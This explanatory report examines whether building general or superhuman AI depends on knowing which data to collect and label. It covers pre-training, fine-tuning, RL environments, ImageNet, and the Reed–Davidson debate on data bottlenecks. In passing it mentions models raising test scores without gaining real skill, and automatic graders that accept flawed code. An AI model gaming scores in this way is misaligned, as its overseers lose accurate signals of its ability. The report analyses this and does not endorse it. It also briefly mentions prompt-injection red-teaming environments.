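# The data needed to build general intelligence, and whether only the largest laboratories could assemble it

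## What training data and labels are, and what the claim says

Training data is the material an AI system learns from. It includes text, images, recordings, worked problems, and trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a person or system carrying out a task. A label is any added signal that marks the right or better output, such as a category like "cat", a written answer, a preference between two answers, a score, or a passed test. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to bring its outputs closer to those the labels mark as right or better.

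The claim is that building a general or superhuman intelligence requires knowing which data to collect and how to label it, and that if any firm could do this, it would be one the size of Google. The claim has no known single author, though people have argued for parts of it. In *Where have we been?*, a history of the image collection they built, Li and Deng (2017) quote Alexander Wissner-Gross's 2016 suggestion that datasets, more than algorithms, might be limiting progress towards human-level AI.

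Someone can agree that data decides the matter but deny that a laboratory's size does. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, takes roughly that position in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He thinks better data has driven most recent progress, and that laggards catch up within months because they can copy a rival's data, but not its engineering tricks, through its public interface. The part of the claim about Google is also only a conditional. It rules out everyone smaller than Google but does not predict that Google will succeed.

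### What counts as general or superhuman

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a system with roughly the intelligence of a median human, and "artificial superintelligence" for a general system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. This report uses the terms in the same way. A program that can only play chess is neither, even if it beats every grandmaster. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a higher bar for AGI. It requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for them with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people.

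These definitions describe a mind by what it can already do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, objected to this approach in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said the term AGI caught on as a reaction to "narrow" systems such as chess programs, and went too far. By its standard a human being is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns what a job requires by doing it. He pictures a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet had similarly defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults Chollet for still calling human cognition "general", but grants that definitions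 built on learning have the clear advantage of providing something to measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks.

How much data the builder needs depends on how general intelligence is defined. If it means already having every skill, someone must find data for every skill before the system is released. If it means being able to learn any skill, the builder needs only enough data to produce a good learner, and the rest can come while the system is in use. A learner's sample efficiency is how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill, and people who disagree about the claim very often disagree about how far sample efficiency can improve.

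### How a current model learns

The makers of large language models train them in stages, and the label comes from a different place in each.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model reads a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, and is about three quarters of an English word. For the sentence "She put the kettle on and waited for it to boil", the program shows the model everything before "boil", and the model assigns a probability to each token that might follow. The label is "boil" because the writer wrote it, so nobody has to annotate the text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If it gave "boil" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69, and if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters slightly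 to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next token. Patel estimates that frontier laboratories, the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of their time, repeat this over tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

Pre-training also requires little judgement about what data to collect. In Patel's interview, Sutskever said one of the method's main strengths was that a developer simply wanted all the data. The results were predictable too. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data, gave companies what he called a very low-risk way to invest.

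A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers fine-tune it on written answers. For instance, a lawyer might write a request for the risk section of a securities filing, then draft the section as a competent lawyer would. The request and the answer together are the data, and the answer is the label. The arithmetic can stay the same as before, with the model predicting the lawyer's text token by token. For this data, though, somebody has to decide which requests to cover and whom to hire. The job listings that Patel describes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* illustrate how specialized the work can be. They include roles for specialists to turn legacy documents into polished Word files, legal experts to write realistic merger reviews, and consultants to write template market research.

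In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The task sits in an environment, a piece of software with tools and a scoring rule. To fix a bug in a program, for example, the model opens files, edits code and runs commands, perhaps for thousands of steps. A verifier, a program that decides automatically whether an attempt is correct, then runs a set of tests. The data is the trajectory, the sequence of steps the model produced, and the label is the pass or fail. In the simple form of the method that Sutskever described, that one score is the training signal for every action in the trajectory, so the model learns nothing until the attempt ends. Where no program can judge the work, graders can use a rubric, a list of criteria usually written by an expert.

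If 10 attempts in 200 pass the tests, training makes the model more likely to act as it did in those 10. If none pass, it has no successes to imitate. Patel concludes that a model needs some chance of success beforehand, which developers give it through large numbers of expert trajectories. He also regards reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model rather than by people. The developer uses computing power to generate attempts until the verifier has picked out enough good ones to train on, though people still choose the tasks.

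That choice makes "knowing which data to collect" a nontrivial problem. Sutskever said he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new environments, and that the variety they could produce is enormous. He suspected that researchers, perhaps unintentionally, take their ideas from the public tests on which they want a new model to do well. If he is right, and if models also generalize poorly across tasks, that would help explain why a model could do very well on hard tests and then, when asked to fix a bug, reintroduce one it had just removed. He offered this as a possible explanation, without measurements to support it. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) cites an account from Mechanize, a start-up that builds such environments, in which one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure observed in a frontier model.

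### From labelled pictures to paid experts

Labelling by hand is older than any of this, and its best-known product is ImageNet, a picture collection that Li and Deng began at Princeton University. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, and looked for photographs of each. The poster ImageNet (2009) describes how they first queried Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr in several languages, which produced an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category. People then had to remove the images that didn't match.

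The plan nearly failed because checking the images by hand would take too long. Li and Deng assumed 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate images in each, three people to check every image, and a rate of two images a second. That comes to 600 million seconds, or about 19 years of unbroken work, to be divided among the students willing to do it. They next considered having software do part of the sorting, but a dataset made by machines can only match the best algorithms of its time, an objection that still comes up in arguments about synthetic data. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, saved the project. Through it, 49,000 workers from 167 countries cleaned the data between 2007 and 2010.

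The launch paper, *ImageNet* (2009), reported 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The collection later grew to as many as 14 million images in almost 21,000 categories, according to *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that workers disagreed more about subtle categories, so an image might need five votes to be labelled a Burmese cat but far fewer to be labelled a cat. Independent checkers found that an average of 99.7% of the labels were correct in a sample of 80 categories. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the yearly competition on a subset of these images by a wide margin, which did much to turn the field towards neural networks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) classes the labour behind the collection as "ghost work", a term that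 the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined.

ImageNet only partly supports the claim. Its makers had to work out what to collect and how to label it, and the effort was worthwhile. But they were a university group that relied on large firms for search engines and a labour market, and they gave the dataset away.

In 2009, the year ImageNet launched, three Google researchers also argued for using more data, but advised against waiting for labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) argues that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less. Speech recognition and machine translation are hard tasks, but the essay says they succeeded because people already caption broadcasts and translate documents for their own purposes, which produces examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. Marking the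 parts of speech in a sentence is easier, but people don't routinely do it for their own purposes, so a developer must pay skilled annotators, who work slowly and often disagree. The essay cites one project that encoded the knowledge in a chemistry textbook by hand, at a cost of $10,000 a page.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" favors a trillion-word collection that Google drew from unfiltered web pages and released in 2006. The collection was full of errors and had no annotation, but the paper argues that its size outweighed these faults, since it was a million times larger than the collection one author had used as an undergraduate. The paper also gives an example from photography, a program that fills a hole in a picture with pieces of other pictures. The same algorithm did poorly with thousands of photographs and well with millions.

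The essay is an early statement of the belief that whoever holds more data wins, and it came from a company that held a great deal. It only partly supports the claim, because it advised using what people had already produced, which is nearly the opposite of working out which labels to commission. Larger datasets also bring diminishing returns. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, used 300 million images with more than 375 million noisy labels and found that each further performance gain of the same size took about ten times as many images.

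Halevy and colleagues wrote that their collection could serve as a complete model for certain tasks if someone knew how to extract the model from the data. Next-token prediction later proved able to extract a good deal of it. For some years labelling seemed to be less of a problem, because each token in a text serves as the label for the text before it.

It has since grown again, with a different workforce. ImageNet's workers had to recognise things such as a Burmese cat, while some of the newer work requires professional experience. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes how Scale AI, a data-labelling company, moved from crowd workers to experts with credentials. It also cites reports that OpenAI's "Project Mercury" paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least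 hundreds of experts, and that the firms supplying them have billions of dollars in annual revenue.

### Three kinds of shortage

A developer's data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. Forethought, a research organisation, credits this distinction to the researcher Herbie Bradley.

The simplest of these is quantity. The developer already has the right kind of data but needs more of it, such as more articles like those in Wikipedia or more coding environments no harder than the existing ones. Developers will eventually face this shortage in pre-training because the world's stock of text is finite.

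Training data has a quality problem when its examples of a skill are mostly at too low a level. A collection may have plenty of school mathematics but few step-by-step expert solutions to difficult problems. Experts can write better examples, and a developer can also raise the average quality by filtering out poor ones.

Coverage fails when the data does not show the skill at all. Forethought gives the example of a developer who has many finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one. Reed thinks most work is like this. He argues that training a language model on what people have written about a job is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. No large archive exists of people closing venture funding rounds, for example. Programming is the main exception, because the text is the work itself, and GitHub, the site where programmers store their code,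 holds an immense amount of it.

The claim is strongest for skills that the existing data doesn't cover. Collecting more of a familiar kind of text takes infrastructure and money, but little insight into what is missing. To fill a gap, a developer has to notice that the data lacks a skill, work out what a record of that skill would look like, and find people who can produce or judge such a record.

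People who discuss the claim hold one of four views. Reed and others think general ability must come from data chosen skill by skill, because models become good at the tasks they are trained on. Forethought expects that a better learning algorithm would need little such data, perhaps no more than a person does. A third view, which favours Google, is that only a giant company has the records, users and money to assemble the necessary data. Opponents of this third view argue that other developers can follow by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), by hiring the same experts, or by starting from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

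## The view that general ability must be built from chosen data, skill by skill

The fullest statement of this view is "The Goodhart Singularity" by Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI. He wrote it against a popular forecast, that once AI systems can do AI research unaided they will improve one another inside a data centre and reach superintelligence within about a year. Reed thinks they won't, because a data centre does not contain what a system would need to learn most skills. His argument has five steps:

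1. A system becomes good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. A learner that needs less data would not solve this, because in most cases the relevant data does not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot replace it.
5. Companies will therefore get the data only by putting AI to work throughout the economy.

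The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an isolated system to raise its test scores without getting much better at the work. If he is right, a builder needs a record of each kind of work and can't get most of those records by research alone. This supports the view that general ability must be built skill by skill from chosen data, but it also casts doubt on whether any one company could collect them all.

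### Describing a task and doing it

Reed's evidence for the first step is that current models have uneven skills. He describes a system that can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but can't come close to practising law and consistently loses at tic-tac-toe. He argues that models' skills would be more even if they were accumulating a single general ability. He thinks the unevenness reflects the training data, which for most jobs consists of description, commentary and advice.

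Reed illustrates this with chess commentary. A model trained to predict commentary learns to write what a commentator would write, and nothing in its training checks whether following the advice wins games. He sees the same problem in the card game Dominion, where Anthropic's model Claude writes persuasively about strategy but plays rather poorly.

Researchers have tried something close to the chess experiment. In *SentiMATE*, Kamlish and colleagues (2019) trained a program to identify comments that judged a chess move and decide whether each was favourable, then used those judgements to choose moves. The program beat an opponent that moved at random and a version of the DeepChess engine that looked only one move ahead. Commentary therefore carries some information about good play, though both opponents were weak. *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)* (2024) describes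 a language model that learned from 10 million games in which the Stockfish engine had scored the moves. Its makers claimed that it could reach grandmaster level. The two projects also differ in size and design, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the games add.

Practice has not always been enough either. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, had language models practise chess by reinforcement learning, with another network scoring the quality of their moves. All the models levelled off far below expert play. The researchers found evidence that pre-training had left the models with a poor internal understanding of chess, which reinforcement learning alone might not overcome. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports the same plateau in another model, although practice reduced its illegal moves and stopped its false claims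 of checkmate.

Both results fit Reed's view that general text teaches a model little about how to play. They fit his emphasis on practice less well, because these models stopped improving despite practice. The benefit of practice evidently depends on the learner too, since AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, started with little more than the rules of chess and surpassed every human by playing against itself.

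Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between knowing and doing in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models a set of buttons that paid out at different, unknown rates. To do well, a model had to keep trying new buttons as well as pressing the best one so far. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was correct, 64% of their actions were greedy, meaning that they chose the best button already tried. Training with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between the models' reasoning and their actions.

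In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, as it moved through a grid with a key and a locked door. They decoded the model's apparent knowledge from its internal activity, then estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given that knowledge. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act at once and 0.268 when they let it reason first. Reasoning, without new training, thus produced part of the improvement Reed expects from practice. Both experiments used fairly small models on toy tasks, so they show that the gap exists but don't measure its size in the strongest current systems.

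### Practice built by hand

Companies now make programming tasks for models to train on. Reed's description of progress as a series of single patches comes from one such company, Mechanize, and he slightly misreports it. According to Mechanize's account, written for job applicants, an engineer spends roughly a week on each task, and the company bundles tasks into environments. The engineer usually starts from something current models do badly, designs a task around it and writes a grader that combines tests with a rubric. Making the grader fair and reliable takes most of the time. The engineer must also read many attempts and explain why the models failed, in case the task itself is at fault. One failure the company likes to find is a model settling an important design question alone instead of consulting the people affected. Mechanize says the ideal task is difficult in several ways, so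 a good one could teach more than Reed's description suggests.

Mechanize has about 35 people. Even if each finished a task every week, the company would produce fewer than 2,000 a year. It expects to automate more of the process, and others already produce tasks in large quantities at low cost. The Centre for Software Excellence's *MindForge* describes SWE-Universe, an Alibaba project that built almost a million checkable coding environments. Software suits this approach because a verifier can test the code. Mechanize says its tasks differ from those that others scrape from public code because its own are rigorously checked.

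Reed uses a thought experiment to argue that other fields can't expect the progress that coding has seen. He asks how good models would be at coding if the internet had never existed but developers had today's talent and computing power. He guesses that reaching the current level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and ten billion hours is about five million working years. Most kinds of work, he says, are in this "no internet" position now. His guess assumes that models would need as much data as today's do, but the thought experiment illustrates how much the progress in coding depended on records that programmers had already made for other reasons.

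In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares replacing such records to needing a couple of decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of practice tasks to learn to polish a Word file. A model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel still thinks this can be profitable for common office tasks, because a company can spread the cost of teaching them over billions of sessions. He is more doubtful about jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day.

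The laboratories' purchases are weak evidence that models generalize poorly, though Reed and Patel both treat them as a sign of it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that training models beforehand to use Excel or a web browser is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. But a laboratory could expect better learning methods in two years and still buy Excel tasks today because customers will pay for the skill. Patel's own point about spreading the cost explains why this could be worthwhile.

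There may be too few of the right people to hire, however much money a company has. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several frontier laboratories. Some of its work involves prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Building these tasks takes expert "red teamers", people who specialize in attacking systems. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, McIntyre said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire" and warned that companies that go too fast will "just produce slop".

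Other suppliers describe a similar shortage. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI training, says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that the market turned from crowd workers to top experts around 2024. Mechanize predicts in *How to fully automate software engineering* that a lack of realistic environments will soon hold back reinforcement learning. All three companies sell what they call scarce, so their claims warrant some caution. McIntyre's warning is more credible because it also limits what his own company can promise.

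### What a data centre cannot rehearse

To practice a skill, a model needs more than a clear test of success. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel points out that models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a website. He thinks this is because practice must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same situation in parallel. A thousand copies can each work on an identical copy of some software, but they can't all go through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

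Developers can build imitation websites to train models on, and Patel expects models to become much better at computer use once they can write good imitations themselves. He sees no similar way to train models to win court cases or build a business. The result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can repeat the attempt a thousand times to find out which step made the difference.

Reed has two objections to simulation. The first is that a system that doesn't yet understand a task can't judge whether it is improving at it. He notes that automatic graders already accept code that the maintainers of real projects would reject. The second, which he calls Hayekian after the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that people reveal what they value through what they buy and do. Information about how they will respond to an offer doesn't exist until they receive one, so even a perfect simulator would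 have nothing to copy. On this view, the only real way to test whether a model can run a restaurant is to have it open one.

Reed illustrates the point with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, which fails soon after the other players begin to move. This shows that plans made without feedback can fail badly, but Reed says he is bad at the game, and a better player's plans might last longer. The restaurant is the better example, because other people's choices are what is missing there.

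Self-driving cars show how slow learning from the world can be. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares their development with AlphaZero's. AlphaZero played games against itself, learned from them and then played better ones. Driving software improved in a similar loop, since better software could drive in more realistic conditions and so produce better data for the next improvement. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, while the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving beyond the last.

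The comparison supports Reed's fifth step and adds a difficulty. Developers need deployment to get the data, but they can't deploy widely until the system is fairly good. Driving is an extreme case, though, since mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that errors in booking travel or serving customers are still serious enough to make learning on the job difficult. Companies eventually collected the driving data themselves, and one of those that succeeded, Waymo, belongs to Google's parent company. The case therefore shows that the work is slow, but that a rich firm could do it for one skill.

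### Who would hold the data

If the missing data lies in other people's work, a laboratory can't assemble it all in advance, whatever its size. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of what organisations know is tacit, meaning it isn't written down. They expect the loop of use and improvement to run separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy concerns and regulation would keep some of the results from AI companies.

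The journalist Timothy B. Lee drew a similar conclusion in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in 2023. He argues that computing power is fungible, because a developer can apply it to any problem, but knowledge isn't. Knowing a lot about French literature, for example, won't help a system design rockets. He therefore expects rocket companies or their partners to make the best AI for designing rockets, and he expects many specialized systems rather than a single one that beats people at everything. This doesn't contradict the claim that if any firm could build such a system, it would be one like Google, but Lee thinks none could.

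Reed concludes that the holders of data have far more power than they realize. His examples are Ukraine, which he says is already using that power, and Europe, which has a large stock of data from its science and industry. A holder's power will depend on how easily a developer can get similar data elsewhere. A developer that wants records of ordinary bookkeeping can ask thousands of firms, so one refusal matters little. But a developer that wants data on the most advanced chip manufacturing would need to get it from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the field, or one of very few others.

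Holders of this data can share it or keep it and train their own models on it. Forethought says most firms refuse to share their data today, but expects high prices, exclusive arrangements and competition to lead many of them to do so. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, two people from Prime Intellect, which sells a platform for training such models, urge companies to train their institutional knowledge into the weights of their own models.

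Some of Reed's suggestions favour very large firms. He thinks an AI company's best strategy may be to take over one industry after another and collect the data as it goes. It could also build factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, which would be slow and expensive. He adds in a footnote that AI companies are their own customers for coding and for some legal and marketing work, and that in Google's case such data may be a crucial resource. If his argument is right, no company can assemble all the data before deployment, but a large enough one might still accumulate much of it afterwards.

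### Whether the data is missing or only unrecorded

Reed's third step depends on the claim that the data does not exist. If there is no relevant data, he argues, then learning from it a thousand times more efficiently still achieves nothing. That is true, but some of the data in his examples does exist. He is confident that no AI company has good evidence on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Yet he also praises Ukraine for using its position as a holder of data, so some data about its war plainly exists. Venture funding rounds, which he also mentions, leave contracts and correspondence in private files. These records exist but developers lack access to them, a problem that agreements with the holders could partly solve.

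In other cases, people do the work every day but nobody records it. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people filming themselves for four months would give an AI about 300 years of experience of their job. Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated the work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and they would have to learn how to use an unfamiliar kind of data. McIntyre thinks recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for present methods. These are reasons to expect delay, and Reed says he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree much more about when it will arrive than about whether it will.

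Data on the results of actions nobody has taken, such as customers' response to a product not yet offered for sale, does not exist, so Reed's wording is accurate here. But human founders don't have that data either. They rely on what they learned in other situations and adjust once customers respond. The lack of this data would therefore stop an AI from matching them only if the AI learned much less well from the first responses.

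Reed anticipates this objection. He doubts that automated researchers could develop a system that learns quickly on the job, because they would lack a varied enough set of real problems to test it on. He may be right, but the builder would then need only enough varied problems to test one good learner, which is much less than a record of every skill. Forethought expects digital tasks, with a few real ones, to be enough.

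### Skills that nobody aimed for

Past progress also counts against the strictest version of the view. Pre-training gave models many abilities without anyone choosing data for each one. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that large language models have made it relatively trivial to build a translation application. Reed himself quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang as saying that larger models used to bring "bundles of capabilities", whereas developers now work to unlock each capability.

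Reed can explain the older gains. Translations and programs are text, so a model that learns to predict text practises translating and programming even if no developer intended it. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that skill needs practice, but it weakens the case for choosing data skill by skill, because a developer who collects a broad enough record of work might get skills they never thought to list.

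Reinforcement learning is a better test, because developers choose the tasks. Patel grants that it has made models better at longer and more ambitious problems within a session. Laboratories are betting that enough such training will produce a general problem-solver that could build a company as well as fix software. Patel says whether this will work is an open empirical question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has remarked that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel sees this as a possible hint against the laboratories' bet, but admits he may be reading too much into it.

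Forethought disagrees with most of the conclusions Reed draws, but it agrees that generalization from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. Reed's main evidence is that he has seen no compelling demonstration of broad generalization, although he says AI companies have pursued the method for well over a year. If a model did well at an unfamiliar job, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had generalized, because laboratories seldom disclose whether its training included similar tasks.

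## The view that a better learner would need little such data

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, agrees with Reed that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, but he doesn't think anyone will have to rely on them. People learn their jobs from a few years of messy experience, so some learning method must exist that needs no more than that. Davidson expects AI systems to find one, after which companies would collect a modest amount of data on each job. If he is right, the first half of the claim is mostly wrong, because at first a builder would only have to work out which data to collect for AI research.

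Davidson looks for shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage in each of three future phases. In the first, AI companies carry on roughly as they do now until their systems match people at AI research. In the second, which he calls a software intelligence explosion, those systems rapidly improve AI software inside a data centre while computing power grows only slowly. In the third, the resulting systems learn the thousands of jobs in the wider economy.

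### Teaching AI systems to do AI research

All three shortages could matter in the first phase. According to Davidson, the limited quantity and quality of data already reduce what developers gain from enlarging pre-training. Coverage may also become a problem, because there is plenty of code but few records of how good researchers decide which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning continues to generalize poorly, a company may have to construct data for most parts of a researcher's work, by recording researchers' screens or building environments task by task. Davidson accepts that this might significantly delay the automation of AI research, but he doesn't estimate the delay and says this phase was not his focus.

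Davidson concedes that Reed's skill-by-skill approach may be necessary for AI research, at least. This is a large concession, because the other two phases depend on the first. But AI companies are unusually well placed to follow this approach, since their own staff do the work. They can see where a model fails and ask a colleague to write a demonstration or a test. The difficulty also depends on what counts as AI research. Transformer includes running enormous computing clusters and producing the chips inside them when it sets out the sceptics' case. Davidson's second phase needs only better software, so it could begin without AI systems that know how to make chips.

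### Rapid progress inside a data centre

The second phase begins when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Davidson expects no serious shortage in the quantity of data from then on, because software progress, as he uses the term, means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and because researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. He grants that some improvements may only help in larger training runs, which could prevent the explosion, but he counts that as a shortage of computing power.

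Data quality worries Davidson more. The usual ways of improving it, filtering and paying experts, rely on skill that people already have, so they stop working at what he calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that human experts and the things they have built can readily supply. To go higher, an AI system would have to think for a long time to write a better demonstration than any it had seen. He believes this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build some environments around tasks they couldn't do themselves. But going past the ceiling would be harder than copying experts, and he admits that forecasts of an explosion, including his own, may have been too aggressive if they mistook past gains from better data for gains from better algorithms.

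He also expects a coverage problem, which he calls a paradigm tax. Most current language models use a network design called the Transformer (unrelated to the publication of that name). Their training data covers it well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such body of writing will exist. They could describe their invention in a paper and train on that, but a learner that needs many varied examples would get little from one paper. They would also have to generate the examples, and models often learn less from synthetic data than from human writing, so for a while AI systems might be worse than people at using techniques that the systems had invented.

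Davidson thinks these problems would slow the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. In a footnote to the version in Forethought's newsletter, he supposes that without a data shortage, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage makes both steps take 50% longer, they take six months and a month and a half. The total rises from five months to seven and a half, but the second step is still four times as fast as the first. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total.

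The example assumes that the shortage slows both steps equally. New techniques might become harder to teach as they moved further from anything people had written about. With Davidson's figures, though, the second step would have to take six times as long as planned to be as slow as the first. His conclusion therefore holds even if the shortage slows the second step considerably more than the first, provided that progress would have accelerated sharply without the shortage.

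One reader of the newsletter argued that good judgement about a fast-changing field has to be learned from few examples, because few exist yet. AI systems may therefore be unable to speed up research much until they learn about as efficiently as people do. In that case, efficient learners would have to exist before the intelligence explosion that is supposed to produce them. Davidson expects AI systems to make up for inefficient learning with their speed, numbers and breadth of knowledge, and to leave the parts of research with the least data to people at first. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of research requires judgement learned from few examples, which nobody has measured.

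### What carries over from one task to another

At the end of the second phase, the systems would be excellent AI researchers that knew little about the details of most other jobs. Davidson relies on a distinction between a trained network and the learning algorithm that produces its parameters. The network usually does badly at tasks unlike those it trained on, but the algorithm often works on very different material. Similarly, a physicist can't practise medicine, but the same brain could have learned either profession.

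Davidson's main example is AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes applying this one algorithm to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with no knowledge of any game beyond the rules. The resulting networks were much less flexible than the algorithm. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well. Similarly, researchers designed the Transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images, sound and robot control, but a Transformer trained only on text can't label a photograph.

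AlphaZero also made its own data. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. When the game ends, the rules determine who has won. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays the next games against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate. Every position becomes training data without a person having to label it.

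This worked because the rules of a game are fixed and completely known. A computer can calculate exactly what position follows from a move, so it needs only computing power to generate more games, and it can tell with certainty who won. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, had to learn how moves changed the game, but it still practised in games that supplied a result. In most work, a computer can neither calculate exactly what an action will lead to nor tell with certainty whether it succeeded. *Echo* (2026) describes the difficulty in ordinary digital workplaces, where an AI agent can collect vast amounts of experience but no program can judge whether its actions achieved what the user wanted.

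AlphaZero also learned very inefficiently. It needed about 20 million games to reach a superhuman level at chess, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), and about 44 million to beat Stockfish. A person playing ten games a day would take about 5,500 years to play 20 million. DeepMind generated them in roughly four hours on 5,000 specialized chips. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a learning algorithm can move between subjects, but not that one can do so with little data. The Transformer doesn't show this either, since it usually needs a large collection of examples in each new medium. Of Davidson's examples, only human learning can move between subjects with little data.

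Davidson sees four ways to close the gap:

- Training from scratch could become more efficient. He is unsure that this alone would reach the human level, because it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved so far. They still learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes.
- Models could learn more within a session, without changing their parameters. They already do this from far fewer examples than training takes, but it doesn't yet work over long periods. Davidson expects that it would require models to store their thoughts in a richer internal form than words.
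- A model could turn a small amount of real data into a larger amount of synthetic data, or practise in detailed simulations of a workplace.
- AI systems could search in parallel for entirely new approaches to learning.

Davidson expects some combination of these to work. That is reasonable in the long run, since the example of people shows that such learning is possible. The example is weaker evidence about whether the search would take months or decades. He bases his short timescale on the second phase, which he expects to compress many years of research into one.

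### Four months of recordings

Even an efficient learner would need some data on each job. Davidson calculates that 1,000 people could supply 300 years of experience in a job by recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras for four months. The exact total is about 333 years, or nearly 700,000 hours of recordings at 40 hours a week. A person can become very good at most jobs in ten years, so the recordings would hold more than 30 times as much experience as an expert has. Where a skill is specific to one role, he expects an AI to shadow the person in that role, as an apprentice would, which would take longer.

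Davidson presents the calculation as showing how quickly people could make the recordings if the whole world cooperated. If 3,000 jobs each needed 1,000 people, three million people would have to agree to wear cameras, and many of them would be helping to train their own replacements. Their employers would also have to agree, as would the patients, clients and colleagues they record.

The recordings must also contain what the learner needs. A camera shows what a buyer looked at before turning down a contract, but it may not show why the buyer turned it down. The length of each recording matters too. A thousand people recorded for four months provide more variety than one person could, but the recordings can't show a year-long project from start to finish, or both a mistake and its discovery more than a year later. A firm's older files could fill part of this gap.

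Finally, the AI must be able to learn from unlabelled raw video. A human apprentice can try things and be corrected, but the AI would have to work out from the video alone which actions mattered and which were mistakes. Davidson replies that people learn from messy data, so a learner as good as a person could too. McIntyre warns that such recordings are too unstructured for present methods, but the plan uses them only after the methods have improved, so the warning is not a direct objection to it.

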